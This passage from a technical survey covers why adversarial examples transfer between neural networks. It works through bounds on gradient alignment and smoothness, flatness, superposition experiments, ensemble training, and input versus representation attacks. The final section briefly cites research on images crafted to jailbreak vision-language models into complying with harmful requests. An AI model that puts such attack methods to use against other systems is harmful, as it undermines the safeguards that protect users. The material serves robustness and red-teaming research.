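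The square root appears because a single perturbation cannot align fully with two different gradients. If the two networks' gradients are at an angle θ, the best compromise for a perturbation of size ε is to point halfway between them, which moves the input ε cos(θ/2) along each. For perpendicular gradients this is 0.71ε. No perturbation of the same size moves the input further than this along both gradients.

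The table gives the value of the bound for a hypothetical pair of networks with average losses of 0.1, ℓ_min = 5, ε = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Longest gradient B | Largest cosine M | Upper bound on transfer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 26.7 |
| 2 | 0 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 6.6 |

In this example, halving the gradient length lowers the bound more than making the gradients perpendicular does. Short gradients lower the bound because they make both networks hard to fool.

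Yang and colleagues stress that perpendicular gradients alone don't prevent transfer. Two decision boundaries can follow almost the same path while zigzagging in different directions. The gradients are then perpendicular nearly everywhere, but a perturbation that crosses one boundary usually crosses the other. Smoothness rules out such zigzags, so perpendicular gradients at the image are stronger evidence against transfer when the networks are smooth.

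### Where the layer norms enter

As in Wang and Farnia's theorem, the layer norms limit the gradient length B and, for activation functions with continuous slopes, the curvature β. A ReLU network's gradient can jump when a unit switches on or off, so in general the network has no finite β and its layer norms limit only B.

Smaller norms always lower the upper bound, but their effect on the lower bound depends on which network has them. A small target gradient makes b larger, because the perturbation has to go further to change the target's prediction. A small surrogate gradient makes a larger, because a perturbation that fools an insensitive surrogate must have gone a long way along the surrogate's gradient. This matches the opposite effects of capping the surrogate's norms and capping the target's.

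Layer norms cannot limit the angle between two networks' gradients. Suppose a network's first weight matrix W₁ is replaced with W₁Q, where Q is a rotation of the input space. Every layer keeps the same singular values, so the operator norms do not change, and neither do the maximum gradient length and curvature. But the direction of the gradients changes by an angle that depends on Q. The rotated network would misclassify ordinary images, so two accurate networks cannot differ by an arbitrary rotation. However, that restriction comes from the training data and the task, and the norms do not reflect it.

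### Training ensembles for different gradients

Yang and colleagues used the theorems to design a training method for ensembles, also called TRS. For every pair of networks in the ensemble, the training loss includes the absolute value of the cosine between their gradients. They took the absolute value because minimising a plain cosine would push the gradients in opposite directions. The loss also penalises the length of the gradients, using the largest value they could find in a small neighbourhood of each image. They intended this as a practical substitute for penalising curvature, which is harder to compute.

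An ablation study removed parts of the method to measure what each contributed. The table shows the percentage of adversarial examples that ensembles trained on MNIST still classified correctly. The attacks had full access to the ensemble, with perturbations bounded in the L∞ norm. DVERGE is an earlier method that makes the networks in an ensemble rely on different non-robust features.

| Training of the ensemble | One step, limit 0.1 | 50 steps, limit 0.1 | 50 steps, limit 0.15 |
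|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine penalty only | 66.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cosine penalty, and gradient length at the image | 91.2 | 73.4 | 30.2 |
| Cosine penalty, and gradient length in the neighbourhood (TRS) | 95.6 | 93.0 | 85.1 |
| DVERGE | 95.8 | 69.2 | 28.8 |

The cosine penalty alone gave no protection against the 50-step attack, as the theory suggests for networks that are not smooth. These figures concern attacks on the whole ensemble, though, and a penalty on gradient length also makes each network harder to fool individually, so attacks on single networks provide more direct evidence about transfer. The networks in a TRS ensemble were still vulnerable to examples crafted on themselves, but few of those examples fooled the other networks. GAL, an older method with a similar cosine penalty but no smoothness term, did not achieve this. In a separate ablation, the smoothness term contributed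 slightly more to robustness than the cosine term, and the ensemble needed both.

Yang and colleagues also attacked the ensembles with examples made on ordinary ensembles of three, five and eight networks. They made 18 attempts per image and counted the attack as successful if any attempt worked. On MNIST with a limit of 0.4, the TRS ensemble stayed above 85% accuracy, against 20.2% for DVERGE, the next best. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.06, it stayed above 25%, and every other method fell below 6%. The cosine penalty compared the networks only with one another, not with these surrogates, so shorter gradients in the target, which layer norms can limit, may account for a good part of the gain.

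### Why slightly robust surrogates transfer best

Earlier work had found that a little adversarial training improves a surrogate, while a lot makes it worse. Zhang and colleagues explained this as a trade-off between smoothness and gradient alignment. They trained ResNet-18 surrogates on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 surrogates on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with three random seeds per setting. They measured averages over images, whereas Yang and colleagues took the worst case over all inputs. They measured smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of the loss's second-derivative matrix at each image, so a lower value means a smoother network.

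Adversarial training reduces this eigenvalue, σ, by penalising curvature. At an image where the loss is at a minimum, the gradient is zero, so the worst perturbation of length ε raises the loss by about σε²/2. Training against that perturbation therefore adds a penalty on σ that grows with ε². In the experiments, σ fell steeply for small training perturbations and then levelled off, while the gradient alignment with ordinary targets fell steadily. Transfer rose as long as the gain in smoothness outweighed the loss of alignment.

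They suspected that adversarial training reduces alignment because it changes the distribution of the training data. They tested this on their surrogates trained with data augmentation, including Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. A surrogate trained with Mixup had a cosine of 0.035 with an ordinary VGG-16, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary surrogate. When the VGG-16 was also trained with Mixup, the cosine was 0.160 for the Mixup surrogate and 0.038 for the ordinary one. Alignment depends heavily on whether two networks were trained on the same kind of data, which the norms of the networks don't measure.

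Label smoothing, which replaces the certain labels in the training data with less certain ones, is an even clearer case of smoothness not making up for lost alignment. It made the surrogates smoother but reduced their cosine with the VGG-16 to 0.047. Under a limit of 8/255, their adversarial examples fooled the VGG-16 about 45% to 47% of the time, compared with 71.4% for an ordinary surrogate.

Other training methods increase smoothness without altering the data. Some penalise the length of the loss gradient or the size of the Jacobian of the logits, both with respect to the input. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Gubri and colleagues also used, acts on the weights instead. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the gradients of a ResNet-18 surrogate and an ordinary VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, and the untargeted transfer rates in per cent.

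| Training of the surrogate | Cosine with VGG-16 | To VGG-16, 4/255 | To VGG-16, 8/255 | To DenseNet-121, 4/255 | To DenseNet-121, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 42.3 | 71.4 | 70.7 | 93.0 |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 0.139 | 55.6 | 93.2 | 63.7 | 96.9 |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.185 | 65.8 | 91.3 | 84.1 | 97.7 |
| SAM | 0.196 | 64.3 | 94.1 | 88.5 | 99.6 |
| SAM and Jacobian penalty | 0.219 | 70.1 | 96.6 | 91.5 | 99.9 |

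The loss-gradient penalty hardly changed the cosine with VGG-16, so smoothness probably explains most of its gain there. On DenseNet-121, the penalty reduced transfer at 4/255 but increased it at 8/255, which is plausible if smoothness matters more for larger perturbations.

SAM made the surrogates less smooth than the two input penalties did, but it beat each penalty in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons on CIFAR-10. On ImageNette, SAM lost to the loss-gradient penalty in 11 of 12 comparisons and to the Jacobian penalty in all 12. Ranking surrogates by smoothness would therefore fail on at least one of the datasets. Layer norms are also only a loose guide to smoothness.

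Across all the CIFAR-10 surrogates, the transfer rate correlated with gradient alignment at 0.59 to 0.92 and with smoothness at 0.42 to 0.77, depending on the target and the perturbation limit. As the limit grew from 4/255 to 16/255, the correlation rose for smoothness and fell for alignment. A linear regression on both explained 77% to 92% of the variance in transfer rates on CIFAR-10 and 69% to 85% on ImageNette. Adding the surrogate's accuracy and its own vulnerability to the attack improved the fit only slightly.

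These are strong results, but Zhang and colleagues fitted each regression to surrogates of one architecture and to a single target. It is unclear how well the same equation would predict transfer from a different architecture. An attacker also could not compute gradient alignment, the better of the two predictors, because it requires the target's gradient.

### Does flatness guarantee transfer?

An adversarial example is flat if the surrogate's loss stays high when the example moves a little. Several attacks look for flat examples, by analogy with the idea that networks generalise better when their weights lie in a flat region of the training loss. Fan, Li and colleagues (2023) argued in *Transferability Bound Theory* that flatness is not enough for transferability.

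Their theorem bounds D, the target's loss minus the surrogate's loss on the same input. For small perturbations, and under assumptions that include a ReLU surrogate, the average of D² on adversarial examples is at most the average of

D(x)² + C‖δ‖²‖∇D(x)‖² + (1 + C)‖δ‖²‖∇ℓ_s(x + δ)‖² + 2‖δ‖² Σ|∂ᵢ²ℓ_s(x + δ)|

where C is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the distribution of images, and ℓ_s is the surrogate's loss. The terms with D(x) measure how much the two networks differ on the unaltered image. The next term is small when the surrogate's gradient at the adversarial example is short, which is what Fan and colleagues mean by flatness. The last term adds up the second derivatives, and a short gradient does not make it small.

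They illustrate the point with the function sin(x²). At x = 1.25 the slope is almost zero, but the magnitude of the second derivative is about 6.3. At x = 0.81 the slope is 1.28 and the second derivative is close to zero, so the sum of the two magnitudes is much smaller. An attack that minimised only the slope could stop at x = 1.25, the worse point.

The theorem gives an upper bound on the gap between the losses. The gap can be small even when the bound is large, so the theorem does not prove that flat examples with large second derivatives transfer badly. It does show that a short gradient at one point is not enough to guarantee a small gap.

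Gradient alignment also enters the theorem through the gradient of D, which is the target's gradient minus the surrogate's. Its length depends on the angle between them. Fan and colleagues treat this term as small, and as a constant that the attacker cannot change. The attacker cannot change it for a fixed pair of networks, but it is not necessarily small. If two gradients of equal length have a cosine of 0.141, the average for ResNet-18 and VGG-16, their difference is 31% longer than either gradient. The term can still be small if both networks classify the image confidently, since their gradients are then short. But it is the most important term for comparing one pair of networks with another.

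Fan and colleagues built an attack, TPA, that penalises the gradient's length at random points around the adversarial example, which also discourages large second derivatives. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, 10,000 ImageNet images and a limit of 16/255, TPA fooled a VGG-19 on 98.8% of images and a ViT on 93.5%. RAP, an earlier attack that maximises the worst loss in a neighbourhood, fooled the same models on 94.9% and 62.6%. TPA does not seem to be evidence against flatness, since it optimises for a flat region instead of a single flat point. The disagreement is largely about how to measure flatness.

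### Adding the difference between surrogates and targets

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, include both flatness and the difference between networks in one bound. They treat the attacker's surrogates as a sample from one distribution of networks and the possible targets as draws from another. The risk of an adversarial example is the average extent to which it fails as an attack, so the attacker wants it to be low. Their bound on the target risk is

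worst risk on the surrogates near the example + D(T‖S)/c₁ + c₂r + a term for the limited number of surrogates

D(T‖S) compares the distribution of targets T with the distribution of surrogates S only on examples whose surrogate risk is at most r, so differences between the networks on ordinary images or failed attacks do not affect it. The constants c₁ and c₂ control the trade-off between the two middle terms.

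In the simplest version of the theorem, D(T‖S) is the largest difference, over all these examples, between the average risk on targets and the average risk on surrogates. The theorem then reduces to the fact that the gap for one example cannot exceed the largest gap for any. This is uninformative without an estimate of the largest gap, which an attacker who cannot examine the targets has no way to make. Versions based on other measures of difference allow more room for trade-offs but have the same limitation.

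The term for the number of surrogates is also very large in practice. For images with 150,528 values and a neighbourhood as wide as the perturbation limit, it exceeds 1 unless the attacker has more than about 26,000 surrogates. If the risk runs from 0 to 1, the guarantee is trivial with fewer surrogates.

The theorem has been more useful as a guide to choosing surrogates. Zheng and colleagues drew surrogates from four groups, pairing convolutional or transformer-like networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and collected several versions of each network during training. They then searched for an example around which each surrogate's own loss is flat. They report large gains over 23 earlier attacks, and both the variety of surrogates and the search for flatness contributed. Small layer norms could limit how sharply the surrogates' loss changes near the example, but they give no information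 about D(T‖S).

### Matching Jacobians

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared networks through their Jacobians in *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability*. The small perturbation of length ε that moves the surrogate's output farthest is εv, where v is the top singular vector of the surrogate's Jacobian J_s. This perturbation moves the target's output by ε‖J_t v‖, which depends on how the target's Jacobian J_t lines up with v.

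The dependence can be written out exactly. Let σ₁, σ₂ and so on be the singular values of J_t, and let φ₁, φ₂ and so on be the angles between v and the corresponding singular vectors. Then

‖J_t v‖² = σ₁² cos²φ₁ + σ₂² cos²φ₂ + …

The operator norm of J_t is its largest singular value, σ₁, so it does not depend on the other singular values or on the angles between v and the singular vectors. Suppose the target's singular values are 5, 2 and 1, which makes the operator norm 5. If v has cosines of 0.6, 0.8 and 0 with the three corresponding right singular vectors, each unit of perturbation along v moves the target's output by 3.4. If the cosines are 0, 0.6 and 0.8, it moves the output by about 1.4.

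The first-order formula for transfer is the special case of this equation in which the output is the loss. Because the loss is a single number, the Jacobian has one row. Its only nonzero singular value is the length of the gradient, and the corresponding singular vector points along the gradient. The equation then reduces to the length of the target's gradient times the cosine between the two models' gradients. When the output is a full set of logits, a change in the output does not necessarily cause a misclassification.

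Liang and colleagues argue that adversarial transfer and knowledge transfer, which is how well a network trained on one task can be adapted to another, are indicators of each other. For example, if the surrogate can be adapted to reproduce the target exactly by adding a linear layer M on top, then their Jacobians satisfy J_t = M J_s, and any input direction that has no first-order effect on the surrogate has none on the target either.

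One kind of transfer can still occur without the other. If A = diag(3, 1) and B = diag(1, 3), then B = MA with M = diag(1/3, 3), so a linear layer turns A into B exactly. But the direction that A stretches most is the one that B stretches least. This cannot happen if M only rotates the output, because J_s then stretches each direction by the same factor as J_t does, so the two have the same top singular vector.

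## The 2025 study of features that share directions

Transfer is more likely when the loss gradients of two networks point the same way, but the theorems on gradient alignment do not explain why separately trained networks should have similar gradients. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) attribute this similarity to the training data, which they think lead different networks to arrange their features in similar ways. They first circulated the paper in October 2025.

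A feature here is a property of the input that a network represents as a direction in its activations. The more strongly the feature is present, the further the activations move in that direction. A layer with n units can have at most n perpendicular directions, but networks seem to represent many more features than that. They can do this by using directions that overlap, which researchers call superposition. Superposition works because most features are absent from most inputs, so overlapping features rarely occur together. The drawback is interference, in which an active feature also partly activates every feature whose direction overlaps with its own.

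Some overlap is unavoidable in the last layer of many classifiers. For example, a ResNet-18 for ImageNet computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 activations, so the directions for the classes cannot all be perpendicular.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a small network has two hidden units and takes three numbers as input, which measure the evidence for a cat, a dog and a fox. Network A stores cat as (1, 0), dog as (0, 1) and fox as (0.71, 0.71), halfway between them. It scores each animal by the inner product of the activations with that animal's vector. Network B is the same except that it stores fox as (0.71, −0.71).

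| Network | Evidence (cat, dog, fox) | Cat score | Dog score | Fox score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| A | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.06 |
| B | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| B | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

Both networks correctly classify the first input as a cat, and the fox score of 0.71 comes entirely from interference. Adding some dog evidence makes network A classify the input as a fox, although it contains no fox evidence and twice as much cat evidence as dog evidence. The same change lowers the fox score in network B, so the adversarial example does not transfer.

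Stevinson and colleagues use these two arrangements to show that the rank of a network's matrices, the number of independent directions they preserve, does not determine which attacks work. The example shows that operator norms don't determine this either, since in both networks each of the two layers has singular values of 1.41 and 1, and the whole network stretches an input by at most a factor of 2.

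### From correlated inputs to shared attacks

The proposed explanation for transfer is that correlations in the inputs shape how a network's features are arranged, which determines how the features interfere with each other and therefore which perturbations work. Networks trained on data with the same correlations should then be vulnerable to perturbations in the same directions.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this on a synthetic task. Each input consists of k groups of numbers, one group per class. Each number is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1, and the correct class is the group with the largest sum. One linear layer compresses the input into m hidden units, fewer than the number of classes, and another computes the k class scores. The networks reached more than 95% accuracy. Because a formula determines the correct class, the researchers could recompute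 it after each perturbation and count only attacks that changed the network's prediction but left the correct class the same.

For such a network, the perturbation of a given Euclidean length that most raises the score of class t relative to class s is

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s)

where Wₑ is the first layer's matrix and w_t and w_s are the vectors with which the second layer scores the two classes. Each input number changes in proportion to the overlap between its own hidden direction and w_t − w_s. To turn "cat" into "fox" in network A, the formula gives −0.29 for cat evidence, 0.71 for dog and 0.29 for fox, so the attacker should mainly add dog evidence. In network B the entry for dog is −0.71.

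Perturbations from a 50-step gradient attack matched the formula with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two hidden units and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 hidden units. This is weak evidence for the role of superposition, because the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and a gradient attack on a linear network has to follow something close to it. Adding a ReLU and a bias to the output layer left the cosine similarity at 0.92 for the larger network.

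The experiments that varied the amount of compression are more informative. When there were as many hidden units as classes, the networks learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With two hidden units and perturbations of length 0.2, accuracy under attack was 98.7% for two classes, 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight.

To test the effect of correlations, Stevinson and colleagues trained ten networks on each of three kinds of data and compared all 45 pairs of networks within each kind. The first kind had independent inputs, the second had classes in pairs that were active together, and the third had classes on a circle, where neighbours tended to be active together. Networks tend to arrange features that often occur together so that they interfere little. Pairing therefore makes the directions of paired classes perpendicular but leaves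 the other angles free, while the circular data fix the whole arrangement except for a rotation.

The study measured the similarity of two networks by computing the cosine between every pair of class vectors within each network, then correlating the two lists of cosines.

| Training data | Similarity, 6 classes in 2 units | Similarity, 90 classes in 30 units | Transfer rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
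| Independent | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5 |
| Paired | 0.47 | 0.25 | 33 |
| Circular | 0.92 | 0.80 | 98 |

Transfer rises with similarity, as the account predicts, and the differences are large. But the kinds of data also differ in which inputs are active together, which may affect how easily any network is fooled. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of how the features are arranged. Pairing also had little effect on similarity in the larger networks.

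The accompanying theorem adds little. It states that two networks have the same best attacks if rotating the hidden space turns the features and class vectors of one into those of the other. The rotation cancels out between the two layers, so the networks compute the same function and must have the same attacks. The theorem does not cover networks that are merely similar. Only the experiments support the claim that data push separately trained networks towards similar arrangements.

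Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed. They suggested that these examples might transfer between networks if correlations between features strongly influence how the features are arranged. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained networks that compress 100 features into 20 units. Vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per unit but dipped when the features formed opposite pairs, so the arrangement mattered as well as the amount of overlap. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could also explain transfer, but their experiments measure only vulnerability.

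### Attacks on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then looked for the same structure in image classifiers. They trained 12-layer vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and a ResNet-50 on STL-10, which has ten. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores and trained each version with five random seeds. The layer's width ranged from 0.2 to 1 times the number of classes.

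For each successful attack, the researchers computed how much the perturbation changed each class's score. They correlated these changes with the overlaps between each class vector and the difference between the vectors of the wrong and the right class. They left out those two classes because including them would have inflated the correlation. In one example, a perturbation that turned a truck into a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". The table shows the average correlations for a perturbation limit of 2/255.

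| Dataset | Width 0.2 | Width 0.3 | Width 0.5 | Width 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

A narrow layer makes some of this correlation almost inevitable. With two units, all ten CIFAR-10 scores depend on two numbers, so a perturbation that moves the activations from "truck" towards "car" largely determines how the other eight scores change. At full width, the overlaps explain only about 3% of the variation in the scores on CIFAR-10.

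Widening the layer also didn't make the classifiers robust, although removing the compression eliminated adversarial examples in the synthetic task. The transformers classified 11.5% of perturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly at the narrowest width and 13.8% at the widest. Over the same range, accuracy on images with ordinary blur or noise rose from 50.2% to 77.2%, so Stevinson and colleagues argue that vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity. But the small gain on perturbed images also suggests that overlap in the last layer is not the main cause of vulnerability in these classifiers. Overlap in earlier layers, which the experiment did not control, may matter more. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

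The result most relevant to transfer is that networks trained from different random seeds arranged their classes in similar ways, such as placing "cat" close to "dog". The patterns of overlap had correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 between seeds. The tests on image classifiers examined the structure of attacks but did not include transfer rates, so only the synthetic task supports the link to transfer.

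The similarity also disappeared when the researchers adapted a transformer already trained on ImageNet to CIFAR-10. Accuracy was close to 100%, and the classes were spaced about evenly, in an order that differed from run to run. The researchers attribute the similar arrangements in networks trained only on CIFAR-10 to those networks confusing the same classes. If so, overlap in the last layer should contribute less to transfer between highly accurate pretrained models, but this prediction is untested.

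They also trained transformers without the narrow layer and increased weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0. The number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between overlaps and attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay shrinks weights, which tends to reduce layer norms, yet it can apparently increase interference.

Gorton and Lewis also studied layers before the last one in ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. They used sparse autoencoders, which express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which suggests that those networks have less superposition. In the last stage of the network, an unaltered image activated 126 features on average, and an adversarial example from an iterative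 attack activated 351. Both results are indirect evidence, because no one can yet measure superposition in a real network.

### Directions that come from the data

Ilyas and colleagues had attributed transfer to the data in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argued that images contain patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. Separately trained networks learn the same patterns because the patterns are useful, so a perturbation that reverses one can fool them all. In one experiment, they altered images to fool a network into a wrong class, relabelled them with that class and trained a new network on them. The labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network learned to classify unaltered images, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary images.

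In this account, fragility belongs to the pattern itself, whereas for Stevinson and colleagues it depends on how the network stores the pattern. The same pattern would be robust if its direction were perpendicular to those the decision relies on, and fragile if it interfered with them. Their synthetic task partly separates the two ideas. Every number in the input is genuine evidence for its class, so there are no fragile patterns to learn, yet the compressed networks are still vulnerable. Photographs may well involve both mechanisms.

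In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues built a perturbation from the data without using any network. They averaged the MNIST images of threes and, separately, those of sevens, then moved every image a Euclidean distance of 4 towards the other class, along the difference between the two averages.

| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Accuracy on shifted images (%) |
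|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2 | 39 |
| Quadratic | 99.3 | 51 |
| Fully connected network | 99.3 | 43 |
| Convolutional network | 99.9 | 76 |

This result involves no surrogate, so it cannot depend on a surrogate's operator norm. Tramèr and colleagues proved that the perturbation must fool a classifier on some images if two conditions hold. First, the weights of the classifier's last layer must align sufficiently with the difference between the class averages of the activations it receives. Second, the earlier layers must roughly preserve the direction of the shift. The convolutional network failed the second condition and was the least affected.

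For linear classifiers, Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, proved that the data always supply a shared direction. Suppose that the labels yᵢ are +1 or −1 and that some linear classifier gets every training point xᵢ right. Let w* be the weights of the maximum-margin classifier, the one that stays furthest from the nearest points. A standard result states that

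w* = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, with every αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0

Now take any other linear classifier, with weights w and constant b, that also gets every point right, and let γ be its smallest value of yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b). Then

w · w* = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) ≥ γ Σ αᵢ > 0

Including b doesn't change this result, because the αᵢyᵢ add up to zero. The weights w of every accurate linear classifier are therefore at an angle of less than 90° to w*, so moving a point far enough along w* towards the other class makes all of them misclassify it. The norm of w doesn't affect that angle.

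This does not guarantee that an ordinary attack transfers. If w* is (1, 0), two accurate classifiers could have weights of (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each is at 45° to w*, but they are perpendicular to each other, so a step along one classifier's weights does not change the other's output. The theorem also does not limit the size of the perturbation, which may have to be large enough for a person to notice.

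Charles and colleagues extended the result to two linear classifiers trained on separate samples of n points from the same distribution. With high probability, a single direction is adversarial for both on at least

(1 − 2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

points of each sample. Here ρ is the share of points that a classifier gets wrong or classifies with a score below 1, B is the largest possible length of the weight vectors and R is the largest possible length of an input. With 10,000 points and ρ = 5%, the guarantee covers 58% of each sample if BR is 10 and nothing if BR is 40. Smaller weights strengthen it because a score of at least 1 with small weights implies a wide margin.

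### How many directions two networks share

Tramèr and colleagues also estimated how many perpendicular directions around an image are adversarial. Suppose a fraction α of the rise in loss from a step along the loss gradient is enough to fool the network. A step of the same length then fools the network in any direction whose cosine with the gradient is at least α. The squared cosines between one vector and a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so there can be at most 1/α² such directions. If α is 1/5, there are at most 25.

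They constructed these directions for pairs of MNIST networks, using perturbations of length 5. They also drew random perturbations of the same length from the span of the successful directions. The table gives the average number of directions per image and the percentage of these random perturbations that fooled each network.

| Networks | Directions that fool the surrogate | Directions that also fool the target | Random draws that fool the surrogate (%) | Random draws that fool the target (%) |
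|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99 | 89 |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80 | 63 |

The figure of about 25 shared dimensions thus applies to one pair of small fully connected networks. The perturbations were also large, with a length of 5 over 784 pixels, or a typical change of 0.18 per pixel. Szegedy and colleagues needed 0.06 to 0.14 to fool their MNIST models completely.

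Operator norms could affect the size of this adversarial space because the norm of the Jacobian limits the gradient's length, and the number of directions grows with the square of that length. Doubling that length gives four times as many directions if the required increase in loss stays the same. But the surrogate's gradient length does not determine how many of those directions also fool the target.

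Another measurement on MNIST suggests that the decision boundaries of different models lie close together. Along the adversarial direction, the surrogate's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image and 0.32 from the boundary of an ordinarily trained target. A perturbation of length 5 therefore usually crosses both boundaries.

Tramèr and colleagues also constructed a case in which transfer fails. They trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell threes from sevens. Both were more than 98% accurate, and over 60% of the adversarial examples transferred between them. Then they altered two pixels in the centre of each image, giving them the same sign in sevens and opposite signs in threes. The quadratic classifier can tell the digits apart by multiplying the two pixels, but a linear classifier cannot use them. After retraining, flipping the signs of the two pixels fooled only the quadratic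 classifier, and ordinary gradient attacks fooled only the linear one. The models had the same training data but had learned different features. The data can therefore supply a shared direction only if both kinds of model can use it.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives a more recent estimate of dimension, but for vulnerability rather than transfer. It examines the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, this set had about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while natural images of a class had about 10 by the same measure. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust, but the sets of the most robust networks still had about 250 dimensions.

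Such a large set probably comes close to every image, which would explain why a small perturbation can reach it. But Salvatore and colleagues measured each network separately and did not test whether examples crafted on one network fool another. Two networks could each have a "cat" region close to a given photograph of a dog but in different directions, and then attacks would not transfer.

### Transfer in one direction only

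Charles and colleagues also proved that adversarial directions can transfer from ReLU networks to linear classifiers without transferring in the other direction. They considered networks with one hidden layer that output +1 if at least one hidden unit is active and −1 otherwise. The set of inputs for which such a network outputs −1 is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

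Let v be the direction from a training point labelled −1 to one labelled +1. The region where a network of this kind answers −1 is convex, so if an attacker could move along v forever from one point in the region without leaving it, the same would be true from every other point in it, including the chosen −1 point. But the path from that point runs through the +1 point, which the network classifies correctly. Moving along v therefore eventually fools every accurate network of this kind at every −1 point. It also fools accurate linear classifiers, because their −1 regions are convex too.

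The reverse can fail. For example, suppose (0, 0) has the label −1, and (1, 10) and (1, −10) have the label +1. The maximum-margin linear classifier outputs +1 when the first coordinate is above 0.5. A ReLU network can also classify all three points correctly with one unit that is active when the second coordinate is above 5 and another that is active when it is below −5.

| Step from (0, 0) | Linear classifier | ReLU network |
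|---|---|---|
| Along (1, 0), the linear classifier's best direction | Fooled beyond (0.5, 0) | Never fooled |
| Along (1, 10), towards a +1 point | Fooled beyond (0.5, 5) | Fooled beyond (0.5, 5) |

To see whether this happens in practice, Charles and colleagues trained 50 neural networks and 50 linear support vector machines on MNIST, each on 10,000 randomly chosen images. They generated adversarial examples with a 40-step attack under L∞ limits of up to 0.4. Examples from the neural networks fooled the linear models much more often than random noise did, while examples from the linear models fooled the neural networks only slightly more often than noise. Charles and colleagues suggest that perturbations transfer more easily to models with simpler decision boundaries, but leave open whether this holds in general.

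A symmetric score cannot predict this difference, just as it cannot predict the MNIST asymmetry that Goodfellow and colleagues found. Operator norms do not reveal it in the three-point example either, because rescaling the ReLU network's hidden units changes its norms but not its decision boundary.

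## The 2025 comparison of input attacks and representation attacks

The experiments described so far all use attacks that change the input, which every network receives in the same form. An attacker can instead perturb the activations at an inner layer, where separately trained networks may use different coordinates. Gupta and colleagues compared these representation attacks with input attacks in October 2025.

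Gupta and colleagues wanted to explain why altered images transfer between classifiers, and altered text between language models, but altered images had failed to transfer between vision-language models, which take both images and text. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) had altered images so that one such model would comply with harmful requests, but the images did not work on other models. Gupta and colleagues proposed that input attacks can transfer because networks trained on similar data compute similar functions, whereas representation attacks transfer only if the networks also use similar coordinates for their representations.

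### One function, two representations

Their theory starts with a network that turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a vector of H numbers, and multiplies it by readout weights w:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second network holds the same representation transformed by an invertible matrix Q, and its readout weights compensate:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw

The two changes cancel, so both networks compute the same function:

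f̃(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · (QQ⁻¹φ(x)) = f(x)

An input attack replaces x with x + δ. The two networks give the same output on every input, including x + δ, so the attack harms both equally for every Q and every way of choosing δ.

A representation attack adds δ to the activations and raises the surrogate's output by w · δ. In the target, Q no longer cancels:

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x) + δ) = f(x) + w · (Qδ)

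The attack therefore transfers fully only if w · (Qδ) = w · δ, meaning that Q does not change the perturbation's effect on the readout. This holds for every perturbation only if Qᵀw = w, so the target must have the same readout weights as the surrogate.

Suppose w = (3, 4), which has length 5. The best perturbation of length 1 is (0.6, 0.8), and it raises the surrogate's output by 5. The table shows what the same perturbation does to targets that compute the same function.

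| Q | Length of the target's readout weights | Rise in the target's output |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 5 | 5 |
| Rotation by 60° | 5 | 2.5 |
| Rotation by 90° | 5 | 0 |
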